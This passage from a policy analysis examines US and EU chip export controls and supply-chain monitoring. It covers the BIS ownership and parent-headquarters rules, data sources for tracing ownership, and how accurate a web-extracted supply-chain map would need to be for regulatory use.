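3. Add the company to the set if the total is 50% or more.
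4. Repeat the last two steps until no more companies join.

Suppose L is on the Entity List. In the first round, the middle company joins the set because L owns 60% of it. The target stays out because only L's 30% stake in it counts so far. In the second round, the middle company's whole 25% stake also counts, which brings the total to 55%, so the target joins.

The rule's wording covers this combination of a listed owner and a restricted unlisted one, because it adds up stakes held "directly or indirectly, individually or in aggregate", though none of the examples BIS printed shows such a case. Another example shows that stakes are not multiplied along a chain of ownership. Listed firms own half of Company C, which owns 50% of Company D. The rule covers D, although the listed firms' economic stake in it is only 25%.

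The two ways of counting can give very different results:

| What the listed firm holds | Economic stake in the target | Stake counted by the rule | Does the rule cover the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% directly, and 25% through a company it owns 60% of | 45% | 55% | Yes |
| 30% directly, and 25% through a company it owns 49% of | 42% | 30% | No |
| Four 50% stakes in a row, the last one in the target | 6% | 50% | Yes |
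| All of the target, through a company it owns 49% of | 49% | 0% | No |

The first two rows differ only in the size of a stake two steps from the target. A database a year out of date could easily have that figure wrong.

A missing link has the same effect. The target's total falls to 25% without L's direct stake, and to 30% without either of the other two links. In all three cases the target appears to be free of restrictions. If a map contained 80% of all ownership links, and the gaps were random, it would include all three of these links only about half the time (0.8³ = 51%).

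Gaps in an ownership map can hide a restricted company but can't make an unrestricted one look restricted, because adding a genuine stake can only enlarge the set of restricted companies. So if a company reaches 50% on an incomplete map, and the recorded stakes are right, the rule covers it. A company below 50% may still be covered because of stakes the map is missing.

BIS anticipated some of this by treating a significant minority stake, or directors shared with a listed party, as a red flag that calls for more checks. An exporter who knows that a listed party owns part of a customer, but not how much, must find out the size of the stake, apply for a licence or find an exception that applies. L's 30% stake should therefore prompt a search that might uncover the rest. Gaps that hide the listed firm altogether are the most dangerous, because then nothing prompts a search.

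An exporter can break the rule without knowing who owns its customer, although BIS considers what the exporter knew when setting the penalty. Checking the government's public screening list offers only partial protection, because the list doesn't include every company that the listed parties own.

The law firm Lewis Brisbois, in *BIS Issues New 50 Percent Rule on Affiliation*, stresses that the test is ownership, not control. If a listed firm runs a company through a 40% stake, the rule does not cover that company, though BIS can still list it by name. The rule does cover a 50–50 joint venture between a listed firm and a partner that is not listed. BIS recognised this problem and gave ventures with American or allied partners about two months' grace.

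It is hard to say how many companies the rule would cover. BIS estimated that it would lead to 245 more licence applications and 35 more appeals a year, but these figures don't count the companies covered. In its announcement, BIS (2025) noted that applications to supply listed parties generally face a presumption of denial. Many sellers would probably drop an affected customer instead of applying, so the number of companies covered could be far larger than 245.

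The number is hypothetical for now because BIS suspended the rule for a year in November 2025. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. The law firm Crowell & Moring links the extension to the trade truce between the United States and China, which runs to the same date. Until then, the Entity List again covers a listed firm's separate subsidiaries only if BIS names them.

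### Where the parent has its headquarters

A different ownership test is in force for advanced AI chips. Sellers need a licence to supply a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country in "Country Group D:5", the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the test applies everywhere outside the United States, so a Chinese group can't avoid it by ordering through a Malaysian subsidiary.

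The parent test dates from 2023, but its status became unclear in 2025, when BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of chip rules. BIS confirmed in guidance on 31 May 2026 that the test still applied. *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) reported that Chinese technology companies had by then turned to data centres in Southeast Asia for computing power. Beijing protested against the guidance, while trade lawyers saw it as a clarification. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* advises sellers to identify a customer's parent and its headquarters location before shipping.

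The parent test and the 50% rule can give different answers about the same buyer:

| Buyer | Entity List as it applies now | Affiliates Rule (suspended) | Parent test for AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company, wholly owned by a listed Chinese firm | Free unless BIS names it | Covered | Covered |
| Malaysian company, wholly owned by a Chinese firm with no listed owners | Free unless BIS names it | Free | Covered |
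| German company, half owned by a listed Chinese firm and half by a German one | Free unless BIS names it | Covered | No obvious ultimate parent |
| German company, 40% owned and in practice run by a listed Chinese firm | Free unless BIS names it | Free, but with a red flag | Depends on whether a 40% owner counts as a parent |

The parent test needs fewer numbers than the 50% rule, since an official only has to follow the controlling stake upwards until there is no company above. But it is just as sensitive to gaps. Suppose a Singapore data-centre company belongs to a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which belongs to a group in Shenzhen. If the map lacks the last link, the chain appears to end in the Cayman Islands. The result doesn't look wrong, because every ownership chain ends somewhere.

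The location of a firm's headquarters can also be uncertain. Company registers record where a firm is incorporated, which may not be where its managers work. Several of China's largest internet companies are incorporated in the Cayman Islands but run from Chinese cities.

### The November 2026 rule

The parent test left a large gap because it covered buying chips but not renting them. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS took the view in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy an accelerator could therefore rent time on one in another country.

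BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, narrows that gap. Sellers need a licence to export advanced AI chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS decides on applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those used in online shopping and social media.

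Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. A chip's TPP is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800 and the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work as a single system count together, so an operator can't stay below the threshold just by spreading a customer's work over several connected sites.

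The duty continues after the chips arrive. If a data centre later starts providing that much computing power to such companies, its owner or operator needs a licence. A licence would presumably also be needed if a Chinese group bought an existing tenant. Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days from the rule's start, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Operators therefore have to keep track of who owns their tenants, and need to know when a stake changed hands as well as how large it is.

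BIS also requires data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to check their customers for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or a D:5 country. This duty is wider than the licence test. A customer with a 10% Chinese shareholder may not have a Chinese parent, but the company checking it still has to find that shareholder before it can rule out a Chinese parent.

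*Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule that BIS introduced in January 2025, makes foundries presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip, because they often can't tell what a customer will do with it. BIS (2026) updated the rule for foundries and packaging companies, and lists three ways to overcome the presumption. These involve a chip designer that BIS has approved, a designer that meets set criteria for authorisation, or an approved packaging company.

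The November rule gives some designers fewer ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where they are located or where their ultimate parent has its headquarters. A foundry in Taiwan with an order from a start-up in Singapore now has to establish who ultimately owns the start-up. But ownership checks will not catch every front company. When a TSMC chip made for the designer Sophgo was found in a Huawei accelerator, a search of Sophgo's shareholders would have revealed the connection only if Huawei had owned shares in it.

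The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller files certain reports. A false link to an American parent could therefore let a restricted buyer through, whereas elsewhere the usual danger is a missing link.

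### What company websites reveal

The network that Köse and colleagues extracted from company websites contains ownership links, but not the details these rules depend on:

| What an official needs | What the web-extracted network records |
|---|---|
| The size of each stake | Only that one firm "owns/acquired" the other |
| The dates when the stake began and ended | The year of the web snapshot |
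| The legal entity that is buying | A web domain, which may stand for a whole group |
| Every holding company in the chain | Only chip firms whose websites passed the filters |

The missing percentages are the biggest problem. The model could give the same answer for ASML's 24.9% stake in Zeiss's optics subsidiary as for ASML's outright purchase of its light-source supplier. In the worked example, a perfect extraction would produce three ownership links between L, the middle company and the target. These would show that L might own half of the target, but an exporter would still have to find the percentages elsewhere.

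An ownership map should record when ownership ends, because a page that announces a takeover can stay online long after the buyer has sold the company. A map without end dates can miss changes such as the 2023 split of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre operator, from a Chinese gaming company.

Merging companies by web domain removes detail that an export official needs. Köse and colleagues combined Sony Semiconductor Solutions, Sony Semiconductor Manufacturing and an American mobile-phone subsidiary into one node called Sony. The law treats these as separate companies, and an export licence must name the one that is buying. Merging also deletes the links between a parent and its subsidiaries, which are needed to apply the 50% rule. It does help with the parent test, since a subsidiary that shares its parent's website ends up in the right group.

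Holding companies are likely to be missing, because the network includes only firms with a chip-related description and a reliably archived website. An investment vehicle with no staff has little reason to run a website. The middle company in an ownership chain is often such a vehicle, and leaving it out breaks the link between the companies on either side. The new companies that BIS worried about, set up by listed firms to get around restrictions, would be even harder to find.

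Mistakes about the direction of a link would be especially harmful here, because they would turn a subsidiary into its owner's parent.

Web pages are still useful for finding leads. A press release may announce an acquisition before a commercial database records it, and a partnership page may reveal a relationship that involves no shareholding. An official could use these leads to choose which companies to look up in better records.

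### Registers and databases

Orbis, the database Köse and colleagues used to find chip firms, also contains ownership links and is one of those better records. A regulator who has paid for Orbis to build the web-extracted network therefore already has a more suitable source for working out who controls a firm. S&P Capital IQ, which the researchers used to check their supply links, also records ownership.

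Orbis covers large firms better than small ones, and some countries better than others. These gaps are tolerable when looking for the parent of a well-known toolmaker's German subsidiary, but much more serious when tracing who owns a trading company incorporated in Hong Kong last month. BIS points to opaque ownership structures and limited access to accurate data in some countries, and expects tracing ownership to be harder when a firm on a restricted-party list is privately held.

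Specialist vendors combine such sources and calculate the 50% totals for their clients. BIS suggests that exporters may find these vendors helpful, since many already use them to comply with the Treasury's sanctions. Kharon, one such vendor, notes that direct and indirect stakes both count, and that the stakes of several listed parents are added together. Vendors can do this arithmetic reliably, but the accuracy of the result depends on the records they buy.

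National company registers are the natural first source for those records because they have legal force and list separate legal entities. But a register usually covers only companies incorporated in its own country, so tracing an ownership chain through Singapore, the Cayman Islands and China requires three registers. Registers also differ in whether they list shareholders, how often companies must update their entries, and whether anyone checks those entries.

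Beneficial-ownership registers try to name the people at the end of an ownership chain directly. They would help to identify who is behind a front company, but they fit the 50% rule poorly because British and European registers generally record people who hold more than 25%. In BIS's example, Company B's 15% stake was needed to reach the 50% threshold, and a register with a 25% cut-off could leave out whoever was behind that stake. Access is also shrinking in places. The European Union's highest court struck down unrestricted public access to these registers in 2022, and the US Treasury exempted American companies from its reporting requirement in 2025.

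China's records matter most for the parent test. China has a national company register, and commercial services there have long repackaged its contents. But in 2023 the data provider Wind cut off some foreign subscribers' access to information on companies' shareholders and ultimate controllers. Foreign officials may therefore find ownership hardest to check in China, where these rules are mainly aimed.

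A government can also make companies supply the data. Under the Affiliates Rule, anyone applying for a licence to supply a covered company would have to name the company's listed owners, give their percentage stakes and explain how it determined them, or describe what it had tried if it couldn't. BIS would gradually collect records of stakes that no public source contains, but only for companies that somebody had already suspected. The ownership checks in the November rule could produce similar evidence about data centre tenants, if BIS asked operators for it.

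For large, openly structured groups, an official who combines Orbis with national registers can probably identify the ultimate parent and most majority stakes. The results will be much less reliable for private companies, newly incorporated firms and ownership chains designed to be hard to follow.

### When everyone knew the owner

Better ownership data would not have prevented the dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers, because it was already publicly known that the Chinese company Wingtech owned it. The United States had put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, so the Affiliates Rule applied to Nexperia when the rule took effect on 29 September 2025.

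The next day the Dutch government invoked a 1952 emergency law that let it block major decisions at Nexperia. It feared the company's management would move technology and production out of Europe. On 4 October China barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting certain products. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe but packaged about 70% of its chips in China, and carmakers soon warned of shortages. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

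The order was supposed to keep Nexperia's chips available, so the government seems to have underestimated either the risk of retaliation or how much of the supply passed through Chinese packaging plants. Wingtech's ownership of Nexperia did not show this dependence on Chinese packaging, because the vulnerable link ran between factories of the same company. A map that merges each corporate group into a single point would omit that link.

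## Which regulatory tasks could a web-extracted map support?

Officials can ask companies who supplies whom, and some laws let them require an answer. The United States and the European Union have both tried this in the chip industry. A web-extracted map is worth having only if it adds to what they learned.

### What companies tell a government that asks

In September 2021, during the chip shortage, the US Commerce Department sent a questionnaire to chip producers and buyers. According to China Daily (2021), it asked about stocks, backlogs and delivery times, and asked for each product's top three customers. Replies were voluntary, but the department warned that it could make them compulsory if the response was poor.

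More than 150 companies, including nearly every major chip producer, replied to the US Department of Commerce's request for information on the semiconductor supply chain, and they were fairly open about quantities. The department's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) reports that buyers' median stock of the hardest-to-find chips fell from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days' in 2021. Officials could also identify the scarcest products, which were mainly older logic chips, analog chips and the optoelectronic chips used in sensors.

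Companies were much less open about customers. TSMC included no customer-specific information, and Samsung disclosed no customers because of its contracts, according to BNN Bloomberg's *All major chipmakers pledge to give U.S. requested data*. Competition Policy International's *South Korean chip makers will omit handing detailed data to US* relayed that Samsung and SK Hynix had planned to leave out details to protect trade secrets. In *U.S. Commerce Dept says chips shortage to persist, will review some prices*, Shepardson (2022) reported that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that "in a few instances" the department had not got what it needed and would go company by company.

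The department therefore learned a lot about the shortage but, at least from TSMC and Samsung, nothing about who bought the chips. A web-extracted map, by contrast, identifies the partners but has no quantities.

A later survey, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began in January 2024 under the Defense Production Act, legally required companies to answer questions about older-generation chips made in China. The bureau's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors* covers 97 companies that put chips into their products, with nearly $3 trillion in combined annual revenue. Of these, 44% could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese-owned foundries in China, 38% knew that some did, and only 17% could rule it out.

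A government can't compel companies to reveal what they don't know. One respondent told BIS that it buys many parts through distributors, and that suppliers may refuse to share component data they consider proprietary. Taking a product apart doesn't always help, because a chip often has no visible sign of which factory made it. Companies could identify the foundry for only 23% of the products used in defence supply chains that they knew or expected to contain Chinese-made chips.

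The survey worked better for questions that companies could answer from their own experience. BIS also asked 22 chip suppliers why they used Chinese-owned foundries. The suppliers said that no other foundry was available for 31% of the chips those foundries made for them, and that they already used other foundries as well for a further 41%. Officials need this kind of direct evidence about substitution to identify a chokepoint, and a web-extracted map lacks it. The answers may be biased, though, because a company that wants to keep a cheap supplier has a reason to call it irreplaceable.

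### Europe's attempt at a permanent map

The EU's Chips Act, in force since September 2023, gave the European Commission a standing duty to map the chip supply chain and watch for disruptions. The European Court of Auditors (2025) found that the Act set no clear timetable for this work and that the Commission would need an outside contractor. The Commission did not sign that contract until September 2025.

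According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), the Commission's internal monitoring system, SCAN, uses customs data to track how far the EU and its member states depend on imported products. Such data can show, for example, that Europe buys most of a chemical from one country, but SCAN focuses on products rather than the firms that sell them. The Commission can require companies to report their capacity and current disruptions only after the EU formally declares a chip crisis, which it had not done by the time of the evaluation.

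Officials from all 27 EU member states took part in a simulated chip shortage in November 2025. The Commission concluded from the exercise that decision-makers need a mandate to collect precise data early enough to prevent a crisis. Voluntary disclosure seems unlikely to provide that data. When the Commission's contractors surveyed companies for the evaluation, they got 16 replies from the supply chain and seven from industrial users of chips.

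Lotito (2026), in *The European Chips Act*, calls the result partial visibility. Monitoring concentrates on manufacturers and imported products, while information on materials, equipment, design tools, distributors and downstream users remains fragmented. Web extraction could supply some of the missing information, because toolmakers and materials firms describe their customers online. It would help less with downstream users, because Köse and colleagues' method starts from firms whose descriptions mention chips.

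The European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), a proposal to replace the Act, would create a platform where companies share aggregated supply-chain information without commercially sensitive details. After an alert, the Commission could request information from the platform and from individual companies, even without a declared crisis. But companies that join the platform would be exempt from answering these requests, so a firm with a supplier it didn't want to disclose could join, share only aggregated data and avoid naming the supplier. The exemption gives companies a good reason to take part, but it would be safer if it didn't cover questions about suppliers of critical inputs.

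Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Governments’ role in the global semiconductor value chain #1* would make chip companies and their customers responsible for monitoring supply chains. It describes governments as bystanders who will struggle to gather and interpret data detailed enough to anticipate shortages. Relying on companies is plausible for shortages, which they want to anticipate, but much less plausible for export controls, because some companies profit from not checking. The BIS survey also suggests that many chip users know too little about their own supply chains to monitor them. *Chips Act 2 From Crisis to Strategic Vision*, from the European industry association Orgalim, calls processes under the Act, including supply-chain mapping, too complex and too slow.

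### What a court would ask

Companies answer surveys themselves, but software infers a web-extracted link from a page. A government that penalises a firm because of such a link may have to defend that inference in court. The closest precedents concern the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which officials compile largely from public documents.

In January 2021 the Pentagon put the phone maker Xiaomi on a list that would have barred Americans from investing in it. Xiaomi sued, and in March a federal judge in Washington, Rudolph Contreras, blocked the listing. The Pentagon had relied mainly on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and on a Chinese state award for entrepreneurs that its founder had received. The judge pointed out that 5G and AI were ordinary consumer technologies and that hundreds of other business people had received the same award. The Pentagon agreed in May to drop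 the listing. That month the same judge blocked the listing of Luokung, a digital mapping company, for similar reasons.

The Pentagon failed to meet a low standard. American courts generally uphold an agency's factual findings if "substantial evidence" supports them, which means more than a trace of evidence but possibly less than is needed to show that a finding is more likely true than not. The government won later cases under a newer law that defines a military company more broadly. In 2025 Paul Friedman, another judge in the same court, upheld the listings of Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, and DJI, which makes drones. He rejected several of the Pentagon's grounds for listing DJI but found the rest sufficient. DJI had accused the Pentagon of confusing people with common Chinese names and relying on outdated facts. Web extraction is prone to the same errors.

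Some disputes end without a ruling. In August 2024, AMEC, a Chinese maker of etching machines, sued over its listing, and the Pentagon removed it from the list four months later.

The Xiaomi case shows that accurate facts can be insufficient. Both facts about the company were true, so a map with perfect precision could have contained them, but the Pentagon lost because they didn't establish the kind of relationship the law required. A link labeled only "partner" has the same weakness, even if the partnership is real. An agency also has to explain its reasoning. A web page might help it do so, but the single digit that GPT-4o-mini returned for each page in the chip study is not an explanation.

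### Supply-chain maps at the border

US Customs and Border Protection already uses commercial supply-chain maps to enforce the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which took effect in June 2022. The law presumes that goods made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region, or by companies on a government list, involve forced labour. The agency has bought software from vendors including Altana and Sayari, which combine shipping documents, company registers and other records to trace products back through several suppliers. The law also covers electronics, and one of its priority materials is polysilicon, the purified silicon used in solar panels and chips.

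The law reverses the usual burden of proof. Customs can stop a shipment on suspicion, and the importer then has to show that the goods contain nothing from Xinjiang or a listed company. If the goods do fall under the law's presumption of forced labour, the importer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a high standard, that nobody used it. A false link in a map can therefore harm an importer before any official has proved anything, because the importer has to pay for storage and collect documents from suppliers several steps up the supply chain.

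Customs has released thousands of the shipments it stopped, but the number of releases is a poor measure of the maps' error rate. An officer may have stopped a shipment for another reason, and an importer may send innocent goods elsewhere rather than seek their release because the paperwork costs too much. Customs publishes figures on stopped and released shipments but not on how often a mapped link turned out to be wrong. Those errors would be easy to record, and any agency that uses a web-extracted map should record them from the first day.

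Companies on the government list can ask the task force that maintains it to remove them, or go to court. Ninestar, a Chinese printer company listed in June 2023, complained that the government had not explained its decision. In February 2024 the US Court of International Trade refused to suspend the listing. The task force had required only "reasonable cause to believe" that Ninestar had violated the law, and the judge thought Ninestar was unlikely to succeed in challenging that standard. A wrongly listed company could therefore have its goods banned on fairly thin evidence and spend months finding out what that evidence was.

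Publishing a map can also lead to a libel suit. Smart Shirts, a Hong Kong garment maker, sued Sheffield Hallam University over a report on clothing supply chains and Xinjiang. In a preliminary ruling in December 2024, an English court found the report's wording defamatory but did not decide whether it was true.

### How accurate would a map have to be?

The accuracy a regulator needs depends on what it does with the links that software flags. If checking a lead costs $500 and a true one is worth $5,000 to the investigation, any lead with more than a 10% chance of being right is worth checking. A penalty requires far more certainty because a mistake harms someone other than the regulator. No government has set accuracy standards for the four tasks, so the thresholds below are rough judgements.

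| Task | Costlier error | Accuracy that would suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to place a rule | A missed link | 95% of suppliers found, even if half the reported links are false |
| Deciding which firms a rule covers | A false link if a penalty follows, a missed one when screening | For a penalty, documents that prove each link |
| Finding diverted chips | A missed link | Flagged firms several times likelier than average to be diverting chips |
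| Noticing a control point weaken | A missed link | One alarm in five correct, and coverage that stays steady over time |

**Choosing where to place a rule.** A false link wastes an engineer's afternoon on a supplier that doesn't exist, while a missed supplier can defeat the whole rule. Fortunately, a map doesn't need every link to reveal a supplier, because one is enough. If each link has an independent 13% chance of appearing, the rough coverage estimated from the overlap with S&P, the chance of seeing at least one link of a supplier with k customers is

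1 − 0.87ᵏ

The estimated chance that the map includes a supplier is 24% for one with two customers and 95% for one with 22. The real chances are probably more uneven, since a supplier without a usable website could lose all its links at once. The map is fairly likely to include established suppliers, most of which analysts already know, but likely to miss a small newcomer that could undermine a rule. Officials could use it to lengthen a list of possible suppliers, but they shouldn't conclude from it that a supplier has no rivals. To check that, they would need to ask the buyers, as BIS did with users of Chinese foundries.

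**Deciding which firms a rule covers.** Suppose a map flags 500 links between exporters' customers and restricted companies. At the precision measured for the chip network (interval 76% to 95%), between 25 and 120 of those links would be false. That is tolerable for choosing whom to question, since most of the wrongly flagged firms could clear themselves with a few documents. But if officials refused licences based on the same list, they would harm up to 120 legitimate relationships. Human review would help a great deal but not enough, because a reviewer who caught 19 of every 20 false links would still miss between one and six.

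The estimate of 25 to 120 may be too low, because the links officials notice tend to be the surprising ones. Many decisions under the BIS ownership rules also depend on percentages and parent companies that the web map doesn't record. The map is better suited here to suggesting which customers to look up in company registers. Missed links matter more at that stage, since an official may never look up a customer the map didn't flag.

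**Finding diverted chips.** Diversion is rare among the firms that handle chips, so even a good test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 resellers divert chips to forbidden users, and a map flags half of those 20 and 5% of the innocent firms. The list would then contain 10 guilty firms and 49 innocent ones. Only 17% of the flagged firms would be guilty, but that is more than eight times the rate among all resellers, and visiting 59 firms is much easier than visiting 1,000.

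The assumption that the map flags half the guilty firms is generous, because smugglers avoid publishing their connections. If it flagged only two of the 20, the list would have 51 names and 4% of them would be guilty, which is barely better than picking at random given the map's cost. Two of 20 seems closer to reality than half, because a physical teardown revealed Huawei's link to a TSMC-made chip. For finding smugglers, sales records and inspections should come before the map.

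Officials should be especially wary of adding up suspicious links by country. A country whose firms publish more pages, or publish in English, could look worse than a neighbour with more smuggling whose firms disclose less. This matters because BIS says in its November 2026 rule on data centres that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter licensing.

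**Noticing when a control point weakens.** An early warning is useful even if it is often wrong. If a web page suggests that a Chinese foundry has bought its first Chinese-made lithography machine, an analyst can look for a second source before anyone changes a rule. If the purchase goes unnoticed, a government keeps enforcing a control that no longer works.

Consistent coverage matters more than high coverage here. If a map's coverage slipped from 13% to 12% between two years, about 8% of its links would disappear without any change in the industry, roughly as many as the chip network lost during the 2022 shortage. Customs data offer a cross-check. If China's imports of a tool fall while a Chinese toolmaker starts naming new customers, each observation makes the other more believable. Of the four tasks, this one probably suits a web-extracted map best, provided someone fixes the filter that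 excludes recently founded firms' websites.

### A larger test

None of these uses should begin with a precision figure based on 43 reported links. The number of links to check follows from a standard formula, where p is the expected precision and d is the margin of error at 95% confidence:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

With p at 0.884 and d at 0.03, the required sample is about 440 links. At ten minutes per link, one person could check them in about two working weeks. A second person should check the same links independently to show how often careful readers disagree.

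The sample should consist of links rather than pages, with supply, partnership and ownership links scored separately because their scores are likely to differ. About 160 links of each kind would be enough to estimate each score to within five points. The sample should include extra links between little-known firms and extra links from Chinese, Japanese and Korean pages, because mistakes in these are harder for an official to notice.

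A vendor's claim of near-perfect precision needs a different test. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of links are false, a tester would have to check 299 links and find no errors. The result would apply only to the types of link in the sample, and only until the vendor changed the language model.

Coverage is harder to test from public pages, but governments, unlike academics, can compel companies to answer. Suppose a confidential survey obtained 500 supply links from chip factories, and the web map contained 65 of them. The map's coverage of links like these would be 13%, give or take three points, and the estimate wouldn't rely on the doubtful assumptions of capture-recapture. The government could publish the coverage figure and keep the links confidential. This may be the most useful thing a compulsory survey could do for web mapping, and it would need only a few dozen companies.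 But the factories would have to name their suppliers, and TSMC and Samsung withheld similar details about their customers in 2021.

### From a flagged link to a decision

Every link in the map needs a stored source. Fukada and Mizuno keep the web address, the search extract and the time of retrieval. A company may later edit or delete the page, so the map's maintainer should also keep a copy of the page and the sentence that supports the link. For the chip network, Common Crawl already has most of the page copies.

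A person should then read that page before the agency takes any action that affects outsiders. The reviewer has to know the page's language and enough about the industry to tell a purchase of production equipment from a joint appearance at a trade fair. The agency would be wise to hide the model's answer until the reviewer has reached a conclusion, because people who see a plausible answer first tend to agree with it. The reviewer should also check whether the relationship is current and whether the rule covers that kind of relationship, the point on which the Pentagon's case against Xiaomi failed.

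The company is the best source of corrections, since it knows whether it still sells to a customer. Before any refusal or penalty, it should be shown the alleged link and the web page it came from, and given reasonable time to reply. An early warning could ruin a smuggling investigation, so investigators might keep a lead secret while they gather evidence, but they should disclose it before imposing a penalty. Corrections also have to reach everyone who has a copy of the map, because the company will keep losing business if banks and exporters use an old version after an agency has deleted a false link.

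None of this would take much time. Reviewing 500 flagged links at half an hour each would take 250 hours, or about six weeks for one official. The BIS and Commerce surveys, by contrast, took up the time of dozens or hundreds of companies as well as the government's.

### Should governments start now?

The main argument for starting now is that a map of the chip industry costs little by a government's standards, even with data processing and a database licence. The web pages are public, so officials need no new legal powers to read them. The map would also add to the databases that many institutions already pay for. Köse and colleagues found supply links that S&P Capital IQ lacks. If most of these are real, a few weeks' work could give an agency over a thousand new links.

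Officials may use the map for more than it can support. A network diagram with 1,300 firms looks complete, and a busy official may take a missing link as proof that two companies don't trade. The map is presented as one of "discoverable relationships rather than an exhaustive census". A warning label would help a little, but it would be better for the software to return "no public evidence found" instead of a blank, along with the estimated coverage for that kind of firm.

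A bigger long-term problem is that companies with something to hide will delete their customer pages once they learn that regulators read them. Cautious lawyers at other firms may do the same. This seems likely because companies already withhold customers' names from governments that ask directly. The map would lose the most information about links to China, which are the ones export officials most want to see.

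There are limits to how much companies would delete. A small toolmaker that removes its customer list loses an advertisement, and it can't make its customers delete their pages too. Pages that crawlers have already saved will stay in the archives, but they show only past relationships, so they would become less useful for spotting change. A government that expects deletions should build its baseline soon and avoid announcing penalties based on a firm's own marketing. It could also treat the web map as a temporary aid while it negotiates for better data.

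Companies might also publish falsehoods. A start-up can gain prestige by falsely claiming a famous customer, and a firm could invent a partnership between a competitor and a sanctioned company. Requiring a second, independent source for any damaging link would stop the crudest attempts.

The last objection is that the map could be misused. Fukada and Mizuno warn that deeper versions of their method could be used for economic coercion, abuse of competitive intelligence or sanctions evasion. For example, a smuggler could search a published map for resellers with no visible ties to China.

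Keeping the map secret would do little to stop a large state, which could build its own for the same modest sum, though it would do more to stop smugglers and small firms that lack the skills or patience. Secrecy would also prevent outsiders from finding errors in the map. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the method, the test results and totals by country and product type, and to give the detailed links only to vetted researchers and agencies. Each company could inspect its own entries on request, so that it could correct a wrongly listed customer without revealing its real customers to rivals or a hostile government.
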